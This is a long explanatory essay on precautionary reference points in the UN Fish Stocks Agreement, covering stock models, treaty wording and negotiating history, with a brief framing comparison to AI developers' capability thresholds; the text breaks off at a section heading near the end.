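# Precautionary reference points in the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, and what they teach about AI capability thresholds

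## What is a reference point, and why did shared fish stocks need one?

A reference point is an agreed value that fisheries managers use to judge the state of a fish stock or how heavily it is being fished. A stock is a population of one species that scientists assess and managers treat as a unit, such as the cod of the northwest Atlantic. The value can be a weight of fish in the sea or a rate of catching them. When the estimate for a stock reaches that value, managers are supposed to take an action they agreed on beforehand.

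The UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires States to set reference points for the stocks they share. A United Nations conference adopted it by consensus on 4 August 1995, and it entered into force on 11 December 2001, thirty days after the thirtieth ratification or accession (Swan, 2024, *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*). The Agreement builds on the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. States must choose reference points for each stock, decide in advance what they will do if a stock crosses one, and act without waiting for better data (United Nations, 1995). Some AI developers have since adopted similar rules, which name a level of dangerous ability in a model (a capability threshold) at which certain safeguards or a halt will apply. The comparison is worth attempting because the fisheries rules have thirty years of practice behind them, while the AI rules are only a few years old.

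### Who may fish where

The 1982 Convention gave each coastal State control of fishing in an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) reaching 200 nautical miles from its shore. Vessels of any State may fish in the high seas beyond these zones. Many stocks live on both sides of the boundary. A straddling stock occurs in one or more EEZs and in the high seas next to them. Highly migratory species, which the Convention lists by name and which include tunas, swordfish, marlins and oceanic sharks, travel further. Salenius (2021), in *Essays on International Fisheries Management*, describes the herring, mackerel and blue whiting of the northeast Atlantic, which pass through the zones of Iceland, the Faroe Islands, the United Kingdom and Norway, and through a patch of high seas between mainland Norway and the island of Jan Mayen.

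Two groups of States fish such stocks. Coastal States have the fish in their own zones for part of the year or life cycle. Distant-water fishing States send vessels far from home, often to the high seas just outside another State's zone. The Convention required both groups to cooperate but, as Swan notes, gave them no framework for doing so. The high seas' share of the world's marine catch rose from about 5% in the 1970s to more than 10% in the 1980s. By the early 1990s, northwest Atlantic cod and Bering Sea pollock had collapsed.

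When States do cooperate, they mostly do so in regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs), treaty bodies through which they set binding rules for a region's stocks. Several are much older than the Agreement; the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission dates from 1950. The Agreement made RFMOs the main way for States to carry out its duties.

### How much a stock can yield

Manuel Barange of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compared overfishing to a bank account when he spoke to UN News (2025): fleets are taking out more than the interest. The simplest model of a fishery, the surplus-production model, works out what the interest is. It treats the stock as a single weight of fish, the biomass B, and supposes that in a year without fishing the stock grows by

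growth = rB(1 − B/K)

K is the biomass that the sea can support when nobody fishes, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. The surplus is largest when B is somewhere between zero and K, because a small stock has few fish to breed and a stock close to K stops growing as food and space run short.

The example stock has r = 0.4 and K = 1,000, with all weights here and below in thousand tonnes. It grows by 36 a year at a biomass of either 100 or 900. Growth peaks where the slope of the growth curve, r(1 − 2B/K), is zero. This happens at B = K/2, or 500, where the stock grows by rK/4, or 100 a year.

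If a fleet catches exactly as much as the stock grows, the stock stays the same size. The largest catch the example stock can support indefinitely is therefore its peak growth, 100 a year. This is its maximum sustainable yield (MSY), and the biomass that produces it, 500, is called BMSY. Fishing mortality, F, is the rate at which fishing removes fish, treated here as the share of the biomass caught in a year. The F that produces MSY, called FMSY, is 100/500 = 0.2, or half of r. At any other steady F, the stock settles at K(1 − F/r).

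### Why sharing leads to overfishing

If several States fish the example stock, a State that catches an extra thousand tonnes keeps all of it but bears only part of the resulting loss. Left in the water, those fish would have grown and bred, and other States would have caught most of the additional fish. With ten equal fleets, the State that took the extra catch bears roughly a tenth of the loss. If it holds back instead, it gives up the whole catch while its rivals get most of the benefit. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

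McWhinnie (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries*, puts the argument into a model with n identical States, each choosing the fishing effort that earns it most, given what the others do. Two assumptions make the model easy to solve for the example stock. The States value future profit as highly as present profit, and fishing stops paying when biomass has fallen to 100 (an arbitrary figure, for illustration). Biomass then settles at (K + 100n)/(n + 1), with these results:

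| States fishing | Biomass | Fishing mortality | Combined catch a year | Combined profit a year, in fish at market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 0.18 | 99 | 81 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.24 | 96 | 72 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.30 | 75 | 45 |
| 10 | 182 | 0.33 | 60 | 27 |

Together, ten States fish nearly twice as hard as a sole owner would, but get only three-fifths of the catch and a third of the profit. Each State in the model knows r and K exactly and has perfect control of its own fleet, so the result isn't due to ignorance or carelessness. With two States (second row), the catch has hardly dropped but the biomass is already down by more than a quarter, so anyone who watched only the landings would see little wrong.

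Real stocks roughly follow the prediction. McWhinnie used FAO's ratings of 208 combinations of species and sea area, for 1994 and 2002, to estimate how the rating varied with the number of countries in whose waters fleets caught the species, allowing for price, growth rate, climate and national wealth. A stock shared by five countries was 28% more likely to be overfished than a stock in one country's waters, and 60% more likely to be depleted. For ten countries, the figures were 56% and 136%. Contrary to the theory, stocks that fleets also caught on the high seas, the nearest thing to a true commons, were in better shape than the rest. McWhinnie suggests that distance from shore gave them some natural protection, and there is weak evidence in her data that this protection was declining by 2002.

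Salenius repeated the exercise on almost 1,300 stocks from 1980 to 2014, this time counting every State that fished a stock, including those that fished it only on the high seas. Stocks fished by more States were again more likely to be overexploited or collapsed. He had to infer the condition of these stocks from their catch histories, which are weak evidence because catches can fall for reasons other than a shortage of fish. But the relationship ran in the same direction in a smaller set of 142 stocks with biomass estimates. He found no effect of extra States among highly migratory and internationally managed stocks, possibly because the number of States varies little within those groups.

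Sharing a stock makes overfishing more likely, but good joint management can apparently offset much of that risk. Iiyama's summary of FAO's 2025 review reports that 87% of tuna and tuna-like stocks were at sustainable levels in 2021, and credits management plans that fishing countries carried out through their RFMOs. The same review put the share at 29% for deep-sea species, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*. *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026), by the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, reports that the share for all assessed marine stocks is now 62.4%, down from 64.5% two years earlier. Part of that fall reflects a change in FAO's method.

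### How anyone knows the biomass

Managers cannot count the fish in the sea, so a stock assessment estimates the biomass, mainly from two kinds of record. One is the catch, which is how much the fleets removed each year, including fish they threw back dead. The other is an index, a measurement that rises and falls with the biomass. The index may come from research surveys, in which a vessel samples the stock with nets or sonar, or from the fishing fleet's catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per day at sea. An annex to the Agreement requires States to collect or, where appropriate, supply these data, along with the lengths, weights and ages of the fish.

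The catch record and the index together give the size of the stock, which neither gives alone. Suppose the example stock's index falls by half over a period when the fleets took 500 more than growth replaced. Then 500 was half of the stock, so it began at 1,000. An actual assessment does this statistically, by finding the values of r and K whose predicted biomass best fits the whole series of catches and index values. More elaborate models track each year's young fish separately as they age, and most use spawning biomass, the weight of the mature fish alone, which the surplus-production model does not distinguish from total biomass.

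FAO's *The Development and Diversity of Reference Points* explains that catch per unit of effort is a reliable index of biomass only if a unit of effort always takes the same fraction of the stock. Better sonar lets boats take a larger fraction, so their catch rates can stay high while the stock shrinks. Timing is a worse problem. Scientists can tell which growth curve fits a fishery only after the fleets have gone past its peak, so the data needed to estimate maximum sustainable yield (MSY) properly come from overfishing. By the chapter's reckoning, estimates of the effort that yields MSY are rarely accurate to better than 20% either way. Many shared stocks have no usable estimate at all. Swan reports that in 2023 FAO had no assessment or no information for about 30% of straddling and highly migratory stocks.

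### Limits, targets and thresholds

Fishery commissions of the 1960s and 1970s widely used MSY as a target. The example stock shows why that went badly. If the fleets take a fixed 100 a year and a few poor breeding years bring the biomass down to 400, growth is 96 and the stock loses 4 in the first year. Each loss reduces the next year's growth. The biomass falls to 338 after ten years and 105 after twenty, and in the twenty-second year there are fewer than 100 left to catch. If the fleets instead take a fifth of the biomass each year, they catch 80 at first and the stock recovers.

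Fishing at a constant rate is safer, but it does not remove the error in the estimate. If managers aim at an F of 0.2 and miss by up to 20%, the true rate lies between 0.16 and 0.24. The long-run yearly catch is 96 at both ends of that range, so managers cannot tell from the landings which mistake they made. They can tell from the biomass, which settles at 600 under the lower rate and 400 under the higher one. Fishing rates also tend to end up too high rather than too low. Catch rates in a new fishery are high because the boats are running down a stock that built up over many years. The profits attract more boats than the stock can support later, and cutting the fleet back is then expensive.

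*Reference points for fisheries management* (Caddy and Mahon, 1995) grew out of a request from the secretary of the conference then negotiating the Agreement. It proposed that managers treat maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as a limit to stay within and aim somewhere short of it. This approach requires both a limit and a target, and the Agreement uses both.

A limit reference point is a value that managers must keep the stock or fishery at very low risk of crossing. The Agreement treats FMSY as the minimum standard for a limit on fishing mortality, which is an F of 0.2 for the example stock. Managers would normally want a limit on biomass as well. In this example, they set it at 200, a fifth of the unfished level.

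A target reference point is a value that management aims to achieve on average, so the stock will be on the wrong side of it in some years, which is no cause for alarm. With a possible error of 20%, an F of 0.16 is a sensible target for the example stock, since even a 20% overshoot gives only 0.19. The biomass then settles around 600 and the catch at 96, a small loss of catch in return for the safety margin. Doubleday had earlier proposed fishing at two-thirds of the effort that yields MSY, expecting this to bring in about 80% of MSY with much less risk of collapse. For the example stock, the formula gives 89%.

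The word "threshold" causes some confusion. Caddy and Mahon use it as another name for a limit, and the United Nations text mentions only a "predefined threshold" below which biomass should not fall. The word is more useful if a threshold reference point means a value on the safe side of the limit, at which pre-agreed action begins. With a limit of 200 and a target near 600, the managers of the example stock might set the threshold at 400. If the estimated biomass drops below that, they start to cut the catch while the stock is still about twice the limit. A harvest control rule, a formula fixed in advance, can set the size of the cut.

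None of these values changes the incentives in the table above, so each State still gains by catching more. But an agreed value can take away an excuse for not cutting catches. States that would lose from a cut have reason to question the assessment behind it, and assessments are uncertain enough that they can always find something to question. Caddy and Mahon observe that in some cases fisheries bodies had deferred action for lack of a scientific consensus. They proposed that the users of a stock agree in advance on the value and the response, and that the response be automatic. The FAO chapter even ranks a clear and indisputable basis for action above a precise one. The drawback is that biology does not determine whether the limit for a stock should be 200 or 250. Caddy and Mahon call such decisions inevitably arbitrary, but add that managers still have to make them.

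## What do Article 6 and Annex II require?

The Agreement requires the advance decision that Caddy and Mahon proposed. Whether it also makes the response automatic, as is sometimes suggested, depends on the wording of Article 6, which sets out the precautionary approach, and Annex II, whose seven paragraphs give guidelines on reference points.

In a treaty, "shall" creates an obligation and "should" makes a recommendation. The duties in Article 6 all use "shall", while Annex II uses both words. Although Annex II is titled as guidelines, its "shall" provisions bind States as firmly as those in Article 6, because Article 6(3)(b) obliges States to apply the guidelines and Article 48 makes the annexes an integral part of the Agreement.

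### More caution when less is known

Article 6(2) first requires States to be more cautious "when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate". The Agreement gives no baseline for the comparison, so managers who cut a catch limit by 2% because a survey failed have been more cautious, and so have managers who halve it. *The Precautionary Approach in International and EU Fisheries Law* (de Sadeleer, 2020) lists the meaning of "more cautious" among the questions the Agreement leaves unanswered.

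The rest of Article 6(2) is easier to apply. States may not use a lack of adequate scientific information as a reason to postpone conservation measures or fail to take them. FAO's *The Precautionary Approach to Fisheries and Its Implications for Fishery Research, Technology* quotes the fisheries scientist John Gulland, who had already argued in 1983 that flaws in the management system were no excuse for delay. But the 1982 Convention did not itself require a precautionary approach, as Wollensak notes in *Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*. According to de Sadeleer, the traditional practice was to put off conservation measures until there was enough information to support them.

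He also points out, following the lawyer Tore Henriksen, that Article 6 requires managers to apply precaution at all times, to healthy stocks as well as doubtful ones. Under other international instruments, precaution applies only once the evidence has passed some level of certainty.

The rule, though, prohibits only missing science as an excuse for delay. A State that puts off a cut because its fleet is in debt, or because the members of an RFMO cannot agree how to divide the cut, has not used that excuse. The European Union's 2013 fisheries regulation repeats the rule but replaces "shall not be used" with the weaker "should not justify". The EU is a party to the Agreement, so the regulation's wording does not change what it owes the other parties.

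### Deciding the response beforehand

Article 6(3)(b) obliges States to determine reference points for each stock "and the action to be taken if they are exceeded". An RFMO that has adopted a limit but no response to crossing it has therefore done only half of what the clause requires. (For a biomass reference point, "exceeded" has to mean that the stock has fallen below it.)

Under Article 6(4), when a stock approaches a reference point, States must take measures to ensure that it does not cross that point. If it does, they must "without delay" take the action they determined earlier to restore the stock. The Agreement does not define "approached", so for the example stock, with its limit of 200, a threshold of 250 would be as consistent with the text as one of 400.

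The requirement to act "without delay" rules out most of the excuses that Article 6(2) leaves open. Once a stock has crossed a reference point, States can't use debts or a quarrel over shares as a reason to wait. But the requirement only affects how soon States take the action they have already chosen, and they have a wide choice. De Sadeleer, again drawing on Henriksen, notes that the authorities decide the type of measure and the timeframe, and may rebuild a stock slowly so that fishing can continue.

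Suppose the example stock has just fallen to 200 and the aim is to bring it back to BMSY, which is 500. If the fleets stop fishing, it passes 500 after four years. If they fish at an F of 0.1, it takes six years, and at 0.18 it takes thirteen. At 0.2, which is FMSY, the stock approaches 500 but never reaches it. An RFMO could plausibly claim to be restoring the stock under any of the three plans that reach 500. It would be much harder to claim that if its predetermined action were only to hold a meeting.

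The remaining duties cover problems that a reference point may miss. Under Article 6(5), States must monitor a stock more closely when its status is "of concern", review whether their measures are working, and revise them regularly in the light of new information. Regular revision is sensible because assessments change, but a State that dislikes a predetermined cut can present its retreat from the plan as a revision. Article 6(5) refers to revising measures and makes no exception to Article 6(4), so that argument should fail once a stock has crossed a reference point, although the text does not expressly rule it out.

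Article 6(7) requires States to adopt emergency measures when a natural event seriously harms a stock, such as a spell of warm water that kills most of a year's young fish, or when fishing seriously threatens the stock's sustainability. After a natural event, the measures must keep fishing from making the damage worse. Managers don't need to show in either case that the stock has crossed a reference point, so they can act before the next assessment is ready. Emergency measures must be temporary and based on the best scientific evidence available. Article 6(6) adds separate rules for new fisheries.

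### What Annex II adds

Paragraph 1 of the Annex defines a precautionary reference point as a value that scientists estimate through an agreed procedure and that managers can use as a guide. Paragraph 4 goes further, requiring that States "shall" use reference points "to trigger pre-agreed conservation and management action" and have measures ready for when a stock approaches one. The table lists the obligations and recommendations on each subject side by side.

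| Subject | Obligation ("shall") | Recommendation or option ("should" or "can") |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of reference points | Determine them for each stock (Article 6) | Use both limits and targets (Annex II) |
| Stock beyond a limit | Take the predetermined action without delay (Article 6) | Begin action to help the stock recover (Annex II) |
| Risk of crossing a limit | Keep it very low (Annex II) | None |
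| Targets | Do not exceed them on average (Annex II) | None |
| FMSY | Do not exceed it if the stock is not overfished (Annex II) | Treat it as a minimum standard for limits (Annex II) |
| BMSY | Design measures to keep or restore stocks at levels that can produce MSY (Article 5) | Use it as a rebuilding target for overfished stocks (Annex II) |

Summaries of the Annex often omit the difference between the columns. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations environmental talks, wrote that the Annex "requires" both limits and targets, but the text uses only "should". The difference matters little here, because the binding rules in paragraph 5 assume that States have set both. The weaker wording on a stock beyond its limit could do more damage if a State treated it as its whole duty. But the Annex exists to help States apply Article 6, so it is a poor basis for arguing that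 they may ignore Article 6(4).

Paragraph 7 contains the only reference point the Agreement fixes by name. FMSY "should be regarded as a minimum standard for limit reference points". "Minimum" refers to strictness, so for the example stock a limit of 0.15 meets the standard and a limit of 0.25 does not. Earth Negotiations Bulletin called this a significant step forward in fisheries management. According to FAO's review of the first five years of the precautionary approach, scientists at an older body, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), saw a potential conflict with their own convention, which implies that FMSY is the target.

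For a stock that is not overfished, the "should" makes little practical difference, because another sentence of paragraph 7 obliges States to keep fishing mortality at or below FMSY. For an overfished stock, where a firm ceiling would be most useful, the paragraph offers only BMSY as a possible rebuilding target, with no deadline. States' general duties still require them to restore such a stock and keep the risk of crossing its limits very low. But if they have rejected the recommendation and set the limit on fishing mortality above FMSY, they have to keep only the risk of crossing that higher limit very low.

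The text is even vaguer about limits on biomass. Limits are supposed to keep harvesting within "safe biological limits within which the stocks can produce maximum sustainable yield". Read strictly, this would put the biomass limit for the example stock at 500, because at any other biomass it grows by less than 100 a year. On a looser reading, a limit of 200 is enough, since a stock of that size can still recover and produce MSY later. De Sadeleer finds that the Agreement does not specify the level at which a stock is outside safe biological limits. Paragraph 7 adds only that biomass must not fall below a "predefined threshold", which States set themselves. Under paragraph 6, they must set provisional values when they lack the data for better ones.

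The Annex also doesn't put a number on "very low" risk. Suppose the managers of the example stock set their limit on F at 0.2, and the rate they achieve varies around the rate they aim for in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. If "very low" means a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the limit, they can aim for an F of about 0.177, which gives a catch limit of 89 with 500 in the water. If it means one in a hundred, they have to aim for about 0.162, and the catch limit falls to 81. The gap between the two catch limits widens as the estimates get worse. More research would not settle which reading is right. FAO observes that there is no scientific criterion for what risk a society ought to accept, so the parties have to negotiate it. For example, it says that whether to accept a 10% chance of pushing a stock below its safe limit would need careful debate.

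Article 6(4) requires action whenever a stock crosses a "reference point", a term that covers both targets and limits. Read literally, it would require States to launch a recovery plan each time fishing mortality went slightly over target. Paragraph 5 of Annex II supports a more sensible reading, because it requires only that States not exceed targets on average. On that reading, a single year over a target is not a breach, but States must take the predetermined action after even one year beyond a limit.

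### Is the response automatic?

FAO's review described what was new about precaution as measures that would be "automatically enforced, with no exceptions", as soon as managers detected a serious and potentially irreversible effect. It cited a 1992 work by the lawyer Ellen Hey, which came three years before the Agreement. The phrase therefore describes what precaution was expected to mean and cannot be evidence of what States later signed.

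The Agreement supports part of the claim. Once States have adopted a limit and a response, and the stock has crossed the limit, they have a duty to act, and no clause lets them reconsider whether responding is worthwhile. But carrying out that duty still depends on people making decisions that the text leaves open.

Someone has to determine whether a stock has crossed its limit. Article 10 obliges States, working through RFMOs, to obtain scientific advice and review the status of stocks, but it gives no scientific body that power. In the European Union, according to De Sadeleer, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific organization, assesses the risks and gives advice that is not binding in EU law, and the Council of Ministers decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Agreement does not specify what an RFMO should do if its members disagree about whether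 a stock is at 190 or 210.

States also decide how to respond, as the recovery plans for the example stock showed. Article 6(4) requires them to act when a stock is beyond the limit, but the Agreement nowhere requires them to close a fishery, and de Sadeleer confirms that moratoria and bans are up to them. The international lawyers Peter Davies and Catherine Redgwell compared the scheme to a traffic signal with green and yellow lights and no red. Their criticism is fair if a red light means an end to fishing, but too strong if they meant that nothing has to happen beyond the limit.

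An RFMO could fill these gaps, for example by adopting a rule that sets the following year's catch at zero if its scientists' central estimate of biomass is below 200. That rule would specify the action, who makes the finding, and how certain the finding must be. The word "trigger" in paragraph 4 fits such a rule well, but the Agreement does not require anyone to write one.

In recent legal writing, automatic triggers on the high seas are still a proposal. Heinrich's *Introducing Thresholds to Arctic Ocean Governance for Biodiversity Conservation* (2026) proposes thresholds that would automatically set off interim conservation measures, mainly for the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean, and would cover shipping and other activities as well as fishing. In Arctic Relations' summary of the work, *Following Ecological Indicators* (2026), she cites the Agreement's reference points as an existing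 example of thresholds that trigger pre-agreed action. She also describes systems with a soft and a hard limit, where breaching the hard limit can close the fishing zone, and notes that working thresholds of this kind exist mostly in national waters.

### Where the duties apply, and who can enforce them

Most of the Agreement applies only on the high seas, but Article 3 extends Articles 6 and 7 to straddling and highly migratory stocks inside national waters. (Article 7 requires the measures on either side of the boundary to be compatible.) Without this extension, a coastal State could have demanded strict limits from foreign fleets just outside its zone while setting none for its own boats. This was a real risk because, as *The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement* (Juda 2001) points out, most fishing takes place inside the zones, and heavier fishing there contributed to the decline of straddling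 stocks.

Article 3 limits the exception by applying the duties in national waters "subject to the different legal regimes" there, so the coastal State keeps its sovereign rights over the fish. States must also take account of what developing countries are able to do. The Agreement doesn't cover a stock that never leaves one country's zone.

Article 42 bars reservations, which are statements by which a State joins a treaty but excludes some of its provisions. Nobody can join the Agreement and opt out of Article 6. States may still make declarations of how they understand the text, as long as these do not try to change its legal effect. Juda describes three:

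- The European Union declared that the Agreement must not conflict with the freedom of the high seas, and stressed the discretion of the State whose flag a vessel flies over whether to prosecute.
- China took the view that other States may act against a vessel only as far as its flag State has authorized.
- Uruguay declared that the Agreement would work only if measures on the high seas took account of, and were compatible with, those of coastal States.

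In Juda's account, none of these declarations disputes the duty to set reference points. States were apparently more willing to accept thresholds in principle than to accept foreign inspectors on their ships. The ban on reservations applies only to the Agreement itself, so whether a State can avoid being bound by a particular catch limit depends on the treaty of the RFMO that adopted the limit.

Changing the thresholds in Annex II is easier than changing Article 6, at least on paper. Under Article 48, a meeting of the parties can revise an annex by consensus, on scientific and technical grounds, with effect from the day of adoption. If any party blocks consensus, the proposal must go through the ordinary amendment procedure. Half of the parties must first support holding a conference, and an amendment normally enters into force only after two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, and only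 for those that have. A State that objects to a stricter standard for FMSY can therefore delay it for years, but the same rule also protects the present standard from a majority that wants to weaken it.

Lawyers disagree about how far these provisions change the position of a State that wants to keep fishing. De Sadeleer argues that they shift the burden of proof, creating a presumption in favour of conservation, and that economic objectives can no longer outweigh environmental ones. The text only partly supports this reading. A State may not use poor data as a reason to do nothing, but Article 6 does not require a fleet to prove that its catch is safe before fishing. Article 6(3)(c) lists socio-economic conditions among the things managers must take into account, and Article 5 lets economic factors qualify the aim of producing MSY. De Sadeleer also reports that several States were reluctant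 to accept a precautionary "principle", and that the term "approach" prevailed because it was thought to carry less stringent obligations.

A State that believes another has ignored its duties can start the Agreement's dispute procedure, which uses the courts and tribunals of the 1982 Convention. Article 32 keeps the Convention's exception that a coastal State need not accept binding settlement of disputes over its rights to the fish in its own zone, including how it sets the allowable catch. So Article 6 binds a coastal State in its own waters, but other States usually cannot take it to court over how it manages the fish there.

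The *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases gave some idea of how judges might treat uncertain science, although the Agreement was not yet in force. In 1999, Australia and New Zealand objected to a Japanese experimental fishing programme that took Japan over its quota. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea accepted that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but still ordered interim limits on catches. Two of its judges cited the Agreement in their separate opinions. A year later, an arbitral tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order. It held that an earlier treaty between the three countries allowed such cases only if all of them consented.

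## Why did the negotiators agree on thresholds and not on moratoria?

The Agreement does not oblige States to close a fishery, however low a stock falls. A July 1993 draft by five coastal States would have stopped fishing automatically when the catch limit for a stock dropped below a set level. Distant-water fishing States objected, and by the end of March 1994 the negotiating text still included thresholds but no longer included moratoria.

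The conference came out of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. The UN General Assembly convened it that December, on condition that its results be fully consistent with the 1982 Convention, and delegates elected Satya Nandan of Fiji to chair it. They argued over moratoria in March 1994, at the third of six sessions by the count in the conference's Final Act (United Nations, 1995), which includes an organizational week in April 1993 as the first. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–31 March 1994* (1994) lists the March meeting as the second substantive session.

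### The proposal for automatic closure

Argentina, Canada, Chile, Iceland and New Zealand put forward the *Draft Convention on the Conservation and Management of Straddling Fish Stocks* (1993). It had an annex of precautionary measures, which Ecuador reprinted in its *Presentation of the Working Paper for a Draft Convention on the Conservation* (1994). For existing fisheries, the annex called for thresholds at which "previously determined management action will be taken automatically", so that nobody could delay a decision. It also called for a threshold on the total allowable catch, the catch limit for a whole stock. If that limit fell below the threshold, a moratorium would follow automatically.

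Suppose the managers of the example stock set the TAC at 16% of the estimated biomass and put the threshold TAC at 32, which corresponds to a biomass of 200. If the estimate is 210, the fleets may catch 34. If it is 190, the formula gives 30, which is under the threshold, so they may not fish. If the true biomass is 210, an assessment 10% too low would close the fishery, and errors of that size are common.

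The five-State draft applied only on the high seas, so a moratorium would also have stopped foreign fleets from fishing there without requiring the coastal State to stop its own boats inside its zone. Another clause of the annex would have let a coastal State declare an emergency over a straddling stock and set measures by itself for a "reasonable period" while it consulted the other States.

The body of the draft was milder than its annex. It required "appropriate precautionary measures, such as those" in the annex, so the moratorium was an example and arguably not mandatory. But the annex used "shall" throughout, and a distant-water State had little reason to rely on the milder reading.

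### What the distant-water States feared

Before the March session, distant-water fishing States had argued against precautionary management altogether, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They said the idea came from marine pollution control and could not be applied directly to fisheries. They also said that, without technical qualification, it might encourage moratoria.

A factory can often stop discharging a chemical and keep producing, but a fleet cannot catch fish without reducing the stock. If precaution meant avoiding any harm that science could not rule out, it would close most fisheries. That is a reason to specify how much harm is acceptable rather than to reject precaution.

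In July 1993 the conference asked FAO for two papers, one on the precautionary approach and one on reference points (FAO 1994, a later reprint). FAO had both ready on 26 January 1994. The first, *The precautionary approach to fisheries with reference to straddling fish stocks* (1994), distinguished a precautionary "approach" from the precautionary "principle". According to the Bulletin's summary, it gave the benefit of the doubt to the fish but accepted that fisheries must have some impact on stocks if they are to help support human life. It urged States to agree on minimum standards, reference points and critical thresholds. The second was the conference's version of Caddy and Mahon's work. Together, the papers gave delegates an alternative to both unrestricted fishing and a ban, which was to allow fishing up to values agreed beforehand.

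### Two working groups

The conference sent the two papers to separate working groups. The group on the precautionary approach met on 16–18 March under Andrés Couve of Chile, and the group on reference points met on 21–23 March under Andrew Rosenberg of the United States (United Nations, 1994).

Couve's group had trouble from the start. Its members preferred to work from a paragraph in Nandan's negotiating text rather than from the five States' draft or a Swedish paper. The United States then circulated alternative wording, and the debate turned to thresholds and moratoria. The distant-water delegates found both unacceptable, though they later accepted thresholds. It is hard to establish which governments took which position, because Nandan had asked the Bulletin not to attribute statements made in informal negotiations.

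Couve's first revision still contained moratoria, and the distant-water States still objected. But one of them now said that it did not oppose thresholds as such and wanted discretion to set the values case by case and species by species. Ukraine proposed an alternative in *The Precautionary Approach in Fishery Management* (1994), a working paper dated 17 March. It defined precaution as holding catches, under given conditions, to a level known to be below what the standard methods would allow. Under that definition, a doubtful stock would get a smaller catch limit and the fishery would stay open.

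Seven States, with written contributions from three distant-water States, then drafted a compromise. In the second revision, Couve tried to avoid the wording that had caused conflict, but the result pleased few people. One distant-water delegate complained that it did not adequately reflect the compromise, and FAO replied that a careful reader would find many of the new ideas in it. The delegates agreed to send the text to the full conference only as a proposal and after some further changes. The two-page *Proposal on the precautionary approach in fisheries management* (1994) went forward in the name of the group's chairman.

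Rosenberg's group of scientists and technicians got further. Six delegations and two non-governmental organizations sent written suggestions, and by its second day the group had a six-page draft. Its work plan included separating management targets from conservation limits and estimating uncertainty. A distant-water delegate asked for flexible guidelines, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports majority consensus on everything except one paragraph, which treated each stock as a single biological unit throughout its range. Chile would not accept that paragraph, and two more of the five coastal States spoke in support of Chile, because they wanted stronger rights for coastal States over straddling stocks.

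The experts' one open disagreement was over who controls the fish. They may have found thresholds easy to agree on partly because their guidelines contained no numbers. Nobody had to say what the limit for an actual stock should be, or whose boats would stay in port when the stock crossed it.

### Maximum sustainable yield as target or limit

The groups also had to decide how to treat maximum sustainable yield (MSY). The 1982 Convention directs States to keep stocks at levels that can produce it, and Nandan's text of July 1993 repeated this aim. FAO told the delegates that managing for MSY as a target was neither efficient nor safe. The Bulletin quoted one delegate as saying that MSY had become the "holy cow" of the Convention and no longer had the status it once did. The delegate also warned against rushing to enshrine new reference points in the same way. Another wanted to keep MSY only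 as a "philosophical" reference point, and some delegates would have replaced it with an "optimal" sustainable yield.

Nandan told Rosenberg's group that it had to deal with MSY as the Convention defined it. The conference had no mandate to contradict the Convention, so delegates could not discard MSY, but FAO had given them good reason not to use it as a target.

The final text avoids this difficulty because the Convention's duty concerns the size of the stock, while the limit in Annex II concerns the rate of fishing. If managers set FMSY as the limit and aim for a lower rate, the example stock settles above BMSY, so it could still produce MSY if they later allowed heavier fishing. States can therefore obey the Convention while keeping fishing below FMSY.

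### From five paragraphs to seven

The working groups reported on 24 March. Nandan then held informal consultations and distributed the *Revised negotiating text* (1994) on the last day of the session. By the Bulletin's count, delegates had spent five of the session's fourteen days in closed meetings, without the non-governmental organizations.

The new text used "shall" in its general principles. It left out moratoria, which pleased the distant-water States, but required recovery plans "immediately" if a stock crossed its reference points. The Bulletin described the annex as five "watered-down" paragraphs drawn from the working group's guidelines, with uncertainty undefined and the distinction between targets and limits blurred.

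Blurring the distinction between targets and limits did harm because even a well-managed stock often strays past its target, and an immediate recovery plan each time would be unworkable. The stricter the response, the more important it is that only crossing a limit triggers it. At the close of the session, the United States said that both the precautionary approach and the annex needed more work.

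Nandan recast the text as a binding agreement in August 1994, saying, according to the Bulletin, that this was the general feeling he had found in his consultations. He revised it again in April 1995. The duty to respond changed as follows:

| Text | Closing a fishery | Response when a stock crosses the agreed value |
|---|---|---|
| Five States' draft, July 1993 | Automatic if the TAC falls below a threshold | Predetermined action, taken automatically |
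| Revised negotiating text, March 1994 | No provision | Recovery plan, "immediately" |
| Draft agreement of April 1995, with edits of July 1995 | No provision in Article 6 | Action determined beforehand, "without delay" |
| Agreement, August 1995 | No provision in Article 6 | Action determined beforehand, "without delay" |

The third row replaces the second row's named remedy, a recovery plan, with a duty on States to choose a remedy in advance. A recovery plan is more specific than "action", which could be nearly anything. But a State that has to write its recovery plan only after the stock has fallen can spend years negotiating it.

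Article 6 was close to its final form before the last session opened. On 19 July, the United Nations (1995) circulated a marked-up copy of the April draft that already required stock-specific reference points and a response decided in advance. The remaining changes to those clauses were small. The requirement to "observe" the guidelines in the annex became a requirement to "apply" them, and the word "additional" was dropped from the description of the action States must take.

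Annex II took longer to restore. The adopted version has seven paragraphs, separates limits from targets, and states that reference points shall trigger pre-agreed action. The Bulletin traces its provisions to the spring 1994 working group and to FAO's papers. So the negotiators brought back the distinction Rosenberg's group had drawn between limits and targets some time between March 1994 and August 1995. They did less about uncertainty and did not define "very low" risk numerically.

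The July mark-up of Article 6 required States to take emergency measures only after a natural event had harmed a stock. The version adopted on 4 August also requires them when fishing seriously threatens the stock. This is the closest Article 6 comes to the moratorium that the five coastal States had wanted, although a State can meet the requirement with measures much milder than a closure.

### What each side gained

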